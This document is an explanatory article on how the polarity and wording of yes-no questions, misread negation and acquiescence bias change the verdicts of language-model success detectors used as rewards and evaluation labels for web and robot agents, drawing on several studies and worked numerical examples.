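# Question wording and yes-no acquiescence in language-model success detectors

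## What does a language-model success detector ask, and how does the answer become a reward?

A success detector, also called a judge or verifier, is a model that reads the record of an agent's attempt at a task and decides whether the attempt succeeded. Researchers now often use language models for this, or vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The agent may itself be a language model that operates websites, or it may be a program that moves a robot arm. The judge's decision often serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Someone has to write the question that the judge answers. If a different wording changes the judge's answer about the same attempt, the agent receives a different reward for the same behaviour.

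### From a trajectory to a reward

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) opens with a shopping task in which the agent must add the least expensive opaque phone case to the cart. Suppose the agent searches for "opaque phone case", clicks the first result, adds it to the cart and stops. It never sorts by price, and a cheaper opaque case is further down the page. The trajectory is the record of this attempt, including the screenshots, the actions and the final state, with the wrong case in the cart.

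The judge receives the task, the agent's trajectory and some instructions. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Apple system for training web agents, includes the full prompt for its judge. The prompt describes the model as an expert evaluator, lists criteria for the particular task, shows each screenshot with the action that followed, and ends with the question "did the agent successfully complete the task?" If the judge mistakes a filled shopping cart for a completed task, it answers yes. A few lines of code convert that answer into a reward of 1, and training then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did, such as choosing the first search result.

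Real judges make this mistake. In one run that Andrade and colleagues reproduce, the agent was supposed to buy the least expensive red blanket but put the first search result in the cart. One judge marked the run a success even though it wrote that the agent "did not explicitly compare the prices of different red blankets."

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a judge's verdict becomes a reward. The judge receives the task, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots and a history of actions, and must reply SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. A parser converts SUCCESS to 1, and NOT SUCCESS or anything unreadable to 0. It checks for NOT SUCCESS first, because that label contains the word SUCCESS and a search for SUCCESS alone would reward every rejection. A run scores 0 without any call to the judge if the agent did not end it or gave no final answer, and repeated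 formatting errors receive a reward of −1.

The algorithm then compares each run with other attempts at the same task. If R is a run's reward, its advantage is

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Yang and colleagues use groups of five runs. If the phone-case run is the only one in its group to get a 1, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so that run has an advantage of 2 and the others have −0.5 each. The advantage of 2 applies to everything the agent wrote during the phone-case run, including the decision to click the first result.

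Other systems use other labels. The judge in *Weblica* can also return "website failure", which removes the run from the training batch. Andrade and colleagues use success, partial success and failure, mapping success to 1 and the other two to 0.

### Why not write a script?

For some tasks, a script with privileged access to the website's internal state can check success, for example by comparing the cart's contents with the right item. But a person has to write the rules for each task, which quickly becomes awkward. For the phone case, they would have to decide whether the agent must sort by price and how opaque the case must be. Scripts can also be wrong. Andrade and colleagues compared the original scripts of VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 web tasks, with human labels and found that the scripts passed only 58% of the runs that people had called successful. After repairs, the figure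 was 92%. Even a working script checks only part of what happened. One passed an agent that bought the first matching canvas print it found, although nothing in the run showed that the print was the cheapest.

Developers have no privileged access to websites on the live web. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of training systems, all three that train on the live web take their reward from a judge. The systems with rule-based rewards use simulated websites or sites the researchers host themselves, except for one that trains without a live environment.

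*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) treats success detection as visual question answering, the task of answering a question about an image or video, and calls the result SuccessVQA. Human raters marked the moment of success in each recording. The researchers then cut the recordings into clips and paired each clip with a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The correct answer was yes if the clip ended in a successful state and no otherwise. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on these examples for a simulated household, a real robot arm and first-person videos of people. In the first two settings, the detector handled unfamiliar instructions or camera views better than reward models built for the purpose. Every question is worded in terms of success, so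 "yes" always means success in this training data, and a learned bias toward answering "yes" can't be distinguished from a learned bias toward judging that the agent succeeded.

Later that year Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents on a binary reward from a model that they had not fine-tuned. Instead of answering a question, the model scored how well the screen matched a description of the goal, relative to descriptions of other goals, and the reward was 1 if that score exceeded a threshold. The wording of the description still mattered. Agents that had to open an app on a phone learned better when it read "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" than when it read "Open [TASK]".

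Verdicts now have at least four uses. First, they serve as the reward in training. A typical training run in *OpenWebRL* calls the judge 43,200 times. Second, developers use them to filter data. Kar and colleagues kept 51,700 trajectories that their judge had approved, for the agent to imitate before reinforcement learning began. Third, verdicts serve as evaluation labels. Model judges score all three benchmarks on which Yang and colleagues report their agent's success rate. Fourth, a judge can give feedback during a run. In the web experiments of Andrade and colleagues, the judge checks the work when the agent declares itself finished. If the judge finds the work incomplete, it sends comments to the agent, which then continues.

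The phone-case error adds a bad run to the imitation data when the verdict is used as a filter, inflates a score when it is used as a label, and lets the agent stop with the wrong case in the cart when it is used as feedback. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) observe in *FailBench* that robotics systems typically treat such verdicts as ground truth. They tested thirteen detectors on 2,197 robot attempts, and the best reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50.

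### Answers, verdicts and errors

The judge answers yes or no. The verdict is what that answer means for the agent, and it depends on the question's polarity, which is whether the question asks about success or failure. "Did the agent add the least expensive opaque case?" asks about success, so a yes gives a reward of 1. "Did the agent fail to add it?" asks about failure, so the code must invert the answer and give a reward of 0 for a yes.

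A reversed pair is one trajectory judged under both polarities of the question. A consistent judge answers yes to one question and no to the other. If it answers yes to both, it has labeled the same phone-case run both a success and a failure. The inconsistency rate is the share of reversed pairs answered yes-yes or no-no.

This test is fair only if "fail" means exactly "not succeed". If an agent puts an opaque case in the cart, but not the cheapest one, it has done part of the job, and a careful human might say that it neither succeeded nor failed. The prompt has to state that anything short of full completion counts as failure. Otherwise, the judge could answer "no" to both questions without making a mistake.

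Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. An acquiescent judge leans towards yes both when asked whether the phone-case agent succeeded and when asked whether it failed. The opposite tendency is to lean towards no. Framing is a broader term that covers any change to the question or its context that doesn't alter the facts being judged, such as reversing the question's polarity, listing "failure" before "success", or adding a remark that the agent seemed confident. Adding a screenshot of the price list is not a change of framing, because it gives the judge new evidence.

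Suppose that 40 of 100 runs at the phone-case task end with the right case in the cart and 60 do not. The judge labels 36 of the 40 successes as successful, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.9. It also labels 24 of the 60 failures as successful, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.4. The true-negative rate (TNR), the share of failures it correctly labels, is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The judge therefore gives a reward of 1 to 60 runs, 24 of which failed. Kar and colleagues report that their judge agrees with humans 88% of the time, but this figure does not show how the other 12% divides between undeserved rewards and missed successes.

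### What a lean does under each polarity

A lean towards one word pushes the verdict in opposite directions under the two questions.

| | Asked "did it succeed?" | Asked "did it fail?", answer inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge leans towards yes | False positives: the wrong phone case earns 1 | False negatives: the right phone case earns 0 |
| Judge leans towards no | False negatives: the right phone case earns 0 | False positives: the wrong phone case earns 1 |

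A simple model puts numbers on the top row. Suppose that on a share a of all runs the judge answers yes whatever the evidence, and that on the rest it answers according to its reading of the trajectory. Let that reading, on its own, have a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f. Then:

- asked about success, TPR = a + (1 − a)t and FPR = a + (1 − a)f;
- asked about failure, with the answer inverted, TPR = (1 − a)t and FPR = (1 − a)f.

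With a = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the success question gives a TPR of 0.93 and an FPR of 0.44, while the failure question gives 0.63 and 0.14. The same judge looks lenient under one wording and strict under the other. Changing the wording shifts both rates by exactly a, so the difference between them, Youden's J, stays at 0.49. This assumes that the lean toward yes affects all runs equally. If it acts mainly where the screenshots leave the outcome unclear, and unclear runs are more common among failures than among successes, J also changes with the wording.

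### Agreement, misreading and noise

A judge may approve a failed run because of acquiescence, but it may also have misread the run as a success by mistaking the first search result for the cheapest case, or its answers may vary at random. The made-up answers below come from three judges, each with a different one of these faults, on eight runs of the phone-case task. All three give the same answers to the success question.

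| Run | What happened | "Did it succeed?" (all three judges) | "Did it fail?" (agreeing judge) | "Did it fail?" (misreading judge) | "Did it fail?" (noisy judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Failure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Failure | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Failure | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Success | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Success | Yes | Yes | No | No |
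| 7 | Success | Yes | No | No | No |
| 8 | Success | Yes | No | No | No |

A developer who asks only whether the agent succeeded gets a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.5 for every judge, and so cannot tell them apart. Asking whether the agent failed distinguishes them. The agreeing judge answers yes to both questions on runs 1, 2, 5 and 6, and inverting its answers to the failure question lowers its FPR to 0 but also lowers its TPR to 0.5. The misreading judge answers the two questions consistently, so reversing the question does not change its error rates. Improving it requires clearer evidence or a better model.

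The noisy judge and the agreeing judge each contradict themselves on four of the eight runs, so the inconsistency rate alone does not identify acquiescence. The direction of the contradictions is more informative. All four of the agreeing judge's contradictions are yes-yes, while the noisy judge has two yes-yes and two no-no. A judge that flips each answer independently with probability e produces each kind of contradiction with probability e(1 − e). Eight runs are far too few to rely on this difference, since noise alone would make all four contradictions yes-yes one time in sixteen.

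Another check is to ask the same question several times. Noise makes the answers vary, and a majority vote reduces it, but voting doesn't remove a bias that the answers share. Repetition can also miss instability, because developers often set the model to return its most probable answer every time. The instability then stays hidden until a trivial change in wording changes the answer.

Published scores often do not separate these explanations. Two of the thirteen detectors in *FailBench* answered "failure" almost regardless of the recording, and one of them earned a perfect score on a set that contained only failures. Navasardyan and colleagues gave each detector its own standard prompt, without a reversed version, so the scores do not show whether those two are biased toward a word or a verdict. The same doubt applies to over-approval, the opposite tendency to pass failed runs. Andrade and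 colleagues call this "agreement bias", although they define it by the verdict and not by the word "yes".

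## How often does a judge contradict itself when the question is reversed?

Researchers have measured how often judges contradict themselves when a question is reversed, mostly using judges of short texts. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models positive and negated versions of the same yes-no questions. GPT-5 contradicted itself by giving both versions the same answer about 6% of the time, and the three smallest models did so 48% to 66% of the time. None of the models read an agent's trajectory, so a success detector's rate could be higher or lower.

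### Fourteen judges, four tasks

The judges had to decide whether an answer was truthful (1,000 cases), whether a response helped with a prohibited goal (jailbreak detection, 300 cases), whether a comment was toxic (1,000) and whether a sentence was grammatical (1,000). In one version of the jailbreak prompt, the question is "did the RESPONSE provide actionable, concrete guidance that would enable the prohibited goal?" In the other, it is "did the RESPONSE avoid actionable, concrete guidance that would enable the prohibited goal?" The rest of the prompt is identical, with instructions to think step by step, write a one-sentence rationale and then answer Yes or No. For the other three tasks, the opposing terms are truthful and not truthful, toxic and non-toxic, and grammatically correct and incorrect.

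The table gives each judge's inconsistency rate in percent.

| Judge | Average | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.77 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.00 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| o4-mini | 7.57 | 8.6 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.61 | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.89 | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
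| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 7.97 | 11.9 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.23 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.69 | 22.3 | 32.7 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23.69 | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.42 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.72 | 67.0 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51 | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 66.29 | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 |

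A judge that tossed a fair coin for every answer would contradict itself half the time. LLaMA 3.2 1B did much worse on grammar, where it almost always gave the same answer whether the question was about "correct" or "incorrect".

Larger models are generally more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity cases, compared with 6% for the 7B version. A developer who had tested only the 7B model, or only the grammar task, would not have expected this.

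Averaged over all 14 judges, the contradiction rate is 25% for both jailbreak detection and truthfulness and about 17% for both toxicity and grammar. Weak models account for most of this. Among the eight judges with an average below 10%, the rate averages 9.5% for truthfulness, 9.1% for jailbreak detection, 6.1% for grammar and 4.2% for toxicity. Even for these capable judges, the rate roughly doubles from toxicity to truthfulness, so a rate measured on one task is a poor estimate for another.

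### Splitting the contradictions

The inconsistency rate counts yes-yes and no-no pairs alike. To separate them, one also needs the share of yes answers. A consistent judge says yes to exactly one question in each pair, so half of its answers are yes no matter how many of the texts are toxic. A yes-yes pair adds one extra yes and a no-no pair removes one. If YY and NN are the shares of the two kinds of contradiction, then

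share of yes answers − ½ = (YY − NN) / 2.

Hwang and colleagues report this excess for each judge under the name "acquiescence bias". They describe it as mean-centred, which could also mean centred on the average model, but the formula in their appendix subtracts exactly 0.5. Writing I for the inconsistency rate and L for the excess of yes answers,

YY = I/2 + L and NN = I/2 − L.

The averages in the table above give each task equal weight, but the excess is weighted by task size, so the 300 jailbreak cases count for less in the excess. When both are weighted by task size, GPT-5's inconsistency rate is 4.7% and its excess is −1.38 percentage points. Of its 3,300 pairs, about 32 are yes-yes and 124 are no-no.

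| Judge | Inconsistency, weighted by task size (%) | Excess of yes answers (points) | Yes-yes (%) | No-no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | −1.38 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5 | −0.83 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 | −0.57 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.2 | +2.19 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 8.4 | +2.41 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 58.8 | −18.22 | 11.2 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63.4 | +0.19 | 31.9 | 31.5 |

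These splits are approximate for judges that gave some unreadable answers, because Hwang and colleagues weight by the number of readable pairs, while the table uses the full task sizes.

GPT-5 and LLaMA 3.3 70B have fairly similar inconsistency rates, but most of GPT-5's contradictions are no-no and most of LLaMA 3.3 70B's are yes-yes. A judge can have an excess near zero and still be inconsistent. LLaMA 3.2 1B contradicts itself more than any other judge, but it has the smallest excess of all 14 because it gives yes-yes and no-no pairs almost equally often.

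The same arithmetic shows that Qwen 2.5 14B's odd toxicity result did not come from simply defaulting to one answer. The model contradicted itself on 709 of the 1,000 toxicity pairs and on 259 pairs in the other tasks. If all 709 had been no-no, its excess would have been −6.8 points or lower, even if the other 259 had all been yes-yes; if all 709 had been yes-yes, the excess would have been at least +6.8. The reported excess is −3.53, so the toxicity contradictions must include many of each kind.

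### Subtracting ordinary noise

Some of these contradictions would occur even if the question stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues ran each prompt three times on GPT-5-mini and found disagreement in 0.8% of cases, compared with 5.69% when they reversed the question. Random variation between runs therefore explains only a small part of that model's inconsistency. They did not repeat the check on the other 13 judges, and the result could be quite different for the small ones.

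*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) includes this control for every judge. The current version has 880 items and reports results for 25 judges. Each judge sees an item in two wordings and also sees identical prompts twice. The score is the judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings minus its agreement across the identical prompts.

This subtraction can be applied to reversed pairs too. Suppose that a judge, given a particular run of the phone-case task, returns the verdict "success" with probability p when asked whether the agent succeeded. When asked whether it failed, and after the code inverts the answer, the judge returns "success" with probability q. If the answers are independent, the two questions produce conflicting verdicts with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Asking the success question twice produces a conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), and asking the failure question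 twice does so with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of those two repeat rates leaves

extra inconsistency = (p − q)².

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the judge contradicts itself 34% of the time when the question is reversed and 30% of the time when it is repeated, a difference of only 4 points. Yet reversing the question lowers the chance of a success verdict, and hence the expected reward, by p − q = 0.20, or 20 points. Subtracting the probability of no-no, (1 − p)q = 0.07, from the probability of yes-yes, p(1 − q) = 0.27, gives the same 0.20. Noise cancels out in this subtraction, but so do real shifts in opposite directions on different runs, so a study needs both measures.

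The squared term also explains Bellibatlu's warning about noisy judges. A judge that disagrees with itself on identical prompts has less agreement left to lose when the wording changes, so its score moves towards zero and it looks stable. *JudgeSense* therefore treats a result as uninterpretable if the judge's agreement with itself is below 0.90, which excludes 11 of the 98 judge-task combinations.

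All the rewordings in the current version keep the same polarity. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" might become "Is the following statement accurate?", and YES means correct in both. Rewording still reduced agreement on every task.

| Task | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement beyond repeat noise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Factual correctness | Yes or no | 5.7 |
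| Which response is better | A or B | 4.5 |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu set 2 points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. Only the losses for coherence and factual correctness clearly exceed that threshold once models from the same vendor no longer count as independent evidence. The coherence loss is partly due to its five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. Reducing the ratings to high and low cuts the loss to 7.4 points.

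Rewording the factual-correctness question without adding a negation caused a 5.7-point drop on data from TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues also drew on for their truthfulness task. Among their eight stronger judges, reversing the question produced contradictions in 9.5% of cases. One figure can't be subtracted from the other because the judges and prompts differ, but much of the apparent effect of polarity may come from changing the wording at all. A study of reversed questions should therefore include a same-polarity rewording as well as an identical repeat.

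The control also has to run in the same software as the judge. When Bellibatlu moved Claude Haiku 4.5 from direct calls to an agent harness, a program that sent it items in batches of fifty, the model's agreement with itself on factual correctness fell from 1.00 to 0.91. The measured effect of rewording shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0, even though the judge had become less reliable.

In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, from April 2026, the scoring method created false contradictions. Four of its five prompts for factual correctness used YES for a correct response. The other asked "Does this response contain factual errors?", so a correct response required NO. The analysis compared the raw words, so it counted a judge that answered both questions correctly as contradicting itself. Eight of the nine judges appeared to change their verdict on almost exactly the same share of pairs, about 37%.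 Models from different developers are unlikely to share a flaw that precisely, which suggests that the prompt was the cause.

Bellibatlu has since withdrawn those data and removed the inverted prompt, so the current version does not address reversed questions. The same mistake in a success detector would be worse than a misleading statistic, because code that did not invert the answer to "did the agent fail?" would reward the agent for failing.

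### Misread negation is different from a lean

A judge can also contradict itself because it mishandles the word that reverses the question. Suppose a judge reads every phone-case run correctly but treats "did the agent fail?" as "did the agent succeed?" It answers yes to both questions on a successful run and no to both on a failed run. With 40 successes and 60 failures, it contradicts itself every time, and 40% of its answers are yes. The judge has no preference for either word, but its excess is −10 points, which looks like a lean towards no. With 10 successes and 90 failures, the excess would be −40 points.

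Comparing the contradictions with what really happened can separate these causes. The table assumes that the judge otherwise reads the evidence correctly.

| Cause | Contradictions on successful runs | Contradictions on failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lean towards yes | Yes-yes | Yes-yes |
| Lean towards no | No-no | No-no |
| "Fail" read as "succeed" | Yes-yes | No-no |
| Random noise | Both kinds | Both kinds |

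Hwang and colleagues do not break down their pairs by the correct answer, so misread negations could account for some of the contradictions in their data. The toxicity task, for instance, has equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, and a judge that overlooked "non-" would produce a mixture of yes-yes and no-no pairs like the one Qwen 2.5 14B must have produced. *FramingQA* (2026) allows this breakdown because each of its questions on law, medicine, finance and robotics names either the right answer or a wrong one, in both a plain and a negated form.

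Recent models misread negation even in questions that don't call for a yes or no, where a habit of saying yes cannot explain the error. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that eight models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which "Madrid" is a wrong answer. Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers stayed the same, including 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

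Yoon and colleagues also examined the internals of the open model Gemma 3 12B. Negation weakened the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that promote a favourite alternative, such as Paris. In one of the retrieving components, attention to the words that point to the answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its original answer. Repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in that answer. If judges work the same way, they would misread negation most often on the clearest runs, whereas a lean toward yes or no should matter most when the evidence is unclear. Nobody has yet tested that prediction on success detectors, and the finding may not carry over, because asking what is not a capital is stranger than asking whether an agent failed.

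An older experiment by Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, is closer to judging. They gave models a mathematics question with several candidate answers and asked for either the correct ones or the incorrect ones. In one case GPT-4 listed C as correct, then listed C, D and E as incorrect, so C was in both lists, while A and B were in neither. They scored the mismatch between the answers a model listed as correct and those it did not list as incorrect, from 0 to 100. GPT-4 averaged 40 and Llama 3 8B averaged 80.

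Running the prompts five times or replacing "correct" with "right" changed these scores only slightly, so neither noise nor that particular word was responsible. Adding a sentence explaining that the incorrect options are those that are not correct reduced GPT-4's score, which suggests that negation caused some of the problem. Models that made more errors on a separate test of negation also tended to score worse, but the correlation of 0.67 is based on only six models.

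The clearest evidence on current judges comes from *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026), which tested six inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models checked counselling conversations against written rules. Each rule had an affirmative and a negated form with the same meaning, so the correct verdict, "met" or "violated", was the same for both. The models changed their verdict between the two forms in 12.1% of cases with English rules and 14.1% with Korean ones. A simple lean towards "met" cannot explain these changes, because a judge that always said "met" would never change its verdict.

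One Korean rule states that "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". In one conversation, the counselor did summarize, and Claude Haiku 4.5 noted this in its rationale but still returned "violated". It correctly returned "met" under the affirmative Korean version and both English versions. The judge described the conversation accurately but applied the negative rule backwards, so a developer who checked only that description would have missed the error.

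Double negatives like this one are harder than "did the agent fail?" A language model also drafted all the rules, and no human reviewed them. Han and Kim also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, on short Korean conversations they had constructed. It did better, changing its verdict between the affirmative and negated forms in 3.5% of cases when the rules were in Korean and in none when they were in English.

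A judge may also read the negative question correctly but answer whether the result was good instead. The grading prompt in *RubricHub* (2026) tries to prevent this. Some of its criteria describe faults, such as "fails to give the user accurate information", and the prompt explains that an accurate response does not meet that criterion. Without the explanation, a judge might mark the criterion as met because the response is good. In a success detector's answers, this error would be indistinguishable from reading "fail" as "succeed".

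### Questions that are not exact opposites

A reversed pair is a fair test only if exactly one of its two questions should be answered yes. "Toxic" and "non-toxic" come close to meeting this condition. "Provide guidance" and "avoid guidance" fit it less well, because "avoid" can suggest that the response deliberately held something back. A response that tried to help with the prohibited goal but was too incompetent to succeed arguably did neither. A long response could also give concrete guidance on one step and avoid it on another, which would make a yes to both questions understandable.

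A careful judge will answer no to both questions when a case fits neither description, and yes to both when the descriptions overlap and the case fits both. Some of GPT-5's surplus of no-no answers might therefore be legitimate, but cases that fit neither description cannot explain why LLaMA 3.3 70B answers yes to both so often. For success detectors, the usual problem is cases that fit neither description, such as the agent that picks an opaque phone case but not the cheapest one.

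Loose opposites probably do not explain most of the results, though. "Truthful" and "not truthful" differ by a single "not", and the eight stronger judges contradicted themselves on that pair about as often as on "provide" and "avoid". Some of GPT-5's rationales also contradict each other on the facts. One response described a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 answered yes when asked whether it provided actionable guidance, citing its specific design elements, and yes when asked whether it avoided such guidance, because the description was high-level and generic. For a plan to steal from a charity, GPT-5 answered no to both questions, calling the response too vague under the first and specific enough to count as guidance under the second.

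GPT-5 handled the negation correctly in these examples, and each answer follows from its rationale. However, its assessment of how specific the same text was changed between the two questions. A clearer definition of "actionable" might prevent that, but a reminder of what "avoid" means would not. For the phone-case agent, the equivalent would be a judge that calls the search thorough when asked about success and superficial when asked about failure.

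The instructions for writing complements in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) require changing only the polarity and keeping every name, number and time limit the same. "Fails to mention the recommended dose range" becomes "Mentions the recommended dose range", which avoids a double negative. This keeps the wording parallel, but it doesn't settle how to judge a dose range that is mentioned but slightly wrong. If people who answer both questions about the same cases also say no to both, the questions leave a gap. Hwang and colleagues report no such human comparison.

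*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested judges that read agents' trajectories and decided whether each agent had behaved safely under a written policy. Three annotators checked whether each reworded policy was equivalent to the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and risk tolerance. For four inexpensive judges, rewrites that passed this check changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for identical prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, showed no extra changes. The study reworded safety policies and did not reverse a question about success, so it shows that wording can change verdicts on trajectories but gives no inconsistency rate for success detectors.

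## Do language models lean towards yes or towards no?

Many language models say "no" too often, some say "yes" too often, and a model can switch from one to the other when the task or prompt changes. Survey researchers have studied the same problem in people for decades and usually find a lean towards yes.

### Acquiescence in people

Some people who say yes to "Is the weather good?" would answer differently if asked "Is the weather good or bad?" *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses this example to introduce acquiescence and cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is about 10%. The "good or bad" question is a forced choice, so people can't answer it by agreeing. Researchers can also use a reversed pair, asking the same person whether the weather is good and later whether it is bad.

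The most common explanation for people's bias towards "yes" is that they want to make a good impression, defer to whoever is asking, or want to avoid an argument. Survey researchers also suggest that agreeing takes less thought than looking for reasons to disagree. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) considers the possibility that people hear "yes" more often than "no" and so use it as a default. This last explanation could also apply to language models, because they learn from the frequency of words in text.

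Survey researchers such as Schuman and Presser (1981) treat a recorded answer as a product of the questionnaire as well as the respondent. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) applies this idea to language models and notes that a "yes" combines a word, a verdict and a position on the page, so a single answer cannot show which of these led the model to choose it.

### Did Braun's models prefer the word "no"?

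Braun tested five models on legal texts, using seven tasks in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some of the questions were linguistic, such as whether a sentence is a definition. Each question came in several forms. For a contract clause, the neutral form was "What kind of clause is this? Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'." The others included the yes-no questions "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

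In English, replacing the neutral question with "Is this clause valid?" and its equivalents made the models choose the second option ("void" in this example) 31% to 203% more often, depending on the model. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

The paper's counts do not support that conclusion. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so these answers should be compared with "valid" answers to the neutral question. Braun compares them with "void" answers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, said "no" to the English "disagree" questions 1,390 times. That is almost three times as often as it chose the second option under the neutral wording (479), but less than half as often as it chose the first (2,915). In all five models,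 "no" was less common than the first option had been under the neutral wording.

The table shows how often each model favoured the first option in English, as a percentage of 3,394 texts. The last column shows the excess of yes answers, calculated by applying the earlier formula to the "agree" and "disagree" questions.

| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it valid?" (yes) | "Do you agree?" (yes) | "Do you disagree?" (no) | Excess of yes answers (points) |
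|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 59 | 67 | 41 | +13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 38 | 42 | 22 | +10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 71 | 75 | 47 | +14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 37 | 38 | 8 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 37 | 42 | 43 | −1 |

Every model favoured the first option less often in all three yes-no forms than in the neutral question, whether choosing it required a "yes" or a "no". The models were therefore moving away from that option rather than towards the word "no". This may be because the neutral question always listed that option first. A model that tends to pick whatever comes first would favour "valid" there, but would have no such reason to favour it when the question mentioned only one option. Braun never asked "Is this clause void?", which would have helped to test this. Parikh (2026) similarly objects in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* that a design running in only one direction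 cannot separate a preference for a word from a tendency to agree.

The "agree" and "disagree" questions are opposites, so comparing the answers shows whether a model leans towards yes or no without a neutral baseline. In English, four of the five models answered yes too often, and GPT-4o was close to balanced. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to "Do you agree?" on 38% of the texts and to "Do you disagree?" on 92%, so it must have answered yes to both on at least 30%. Misreading "disagree" as "agree" cannot fully explain this, because it would have put the share of yes answers to the second question between 38% and 62%.

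The same calculation gives an excess of yes answers for all five models in Polish, from 3 to 31 points, and mixed results in German. The results of Hwang and colleagues also suggest a lean towards yes in Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. Braun's data contain more acquiescence than the paper reports and do not show a general preference for "no".

The effect on accuracy depended on the mistakes a model was already making. On one contract task, Mistral had wrongly accepted 40 texts under the neutral question, so a shift towards rejection improved its accuracy. On another task, Llama 3.3 70B had wrongly accepted only nine, and the shift reduced its accuracy.

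### Moral dilemmas give stronger evidence of a lean towards "no"

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. To think like a language model, in this example, is to answer "no" both to "Do you leave the call to help?" and to "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" A model that merely preferred inaction would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

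Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 and found both a preference for inaction and a lean towards "no". In an experiment comparing the models with 474 people, most of the models but not the people leaned towards "no", so those models changed their advice when the question was reworded.

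Another experiment, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers asked both about doing something and about not doing it. According to 404 Media, the average gap between yes and no was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

These results are compatible with the yes excess in Braun's data, even though both studies tested GPT-4o and a Llama 3.1 model. The question of whether a clause is valid has a correct answer that the model can look for in the text, whereas a moral dilemma calls for advice and may have no agreed answer. Success detection is usually more like the legal task, but a vague instruction can leave the judge to decide the standard, such as how opaque a phone case has to be.

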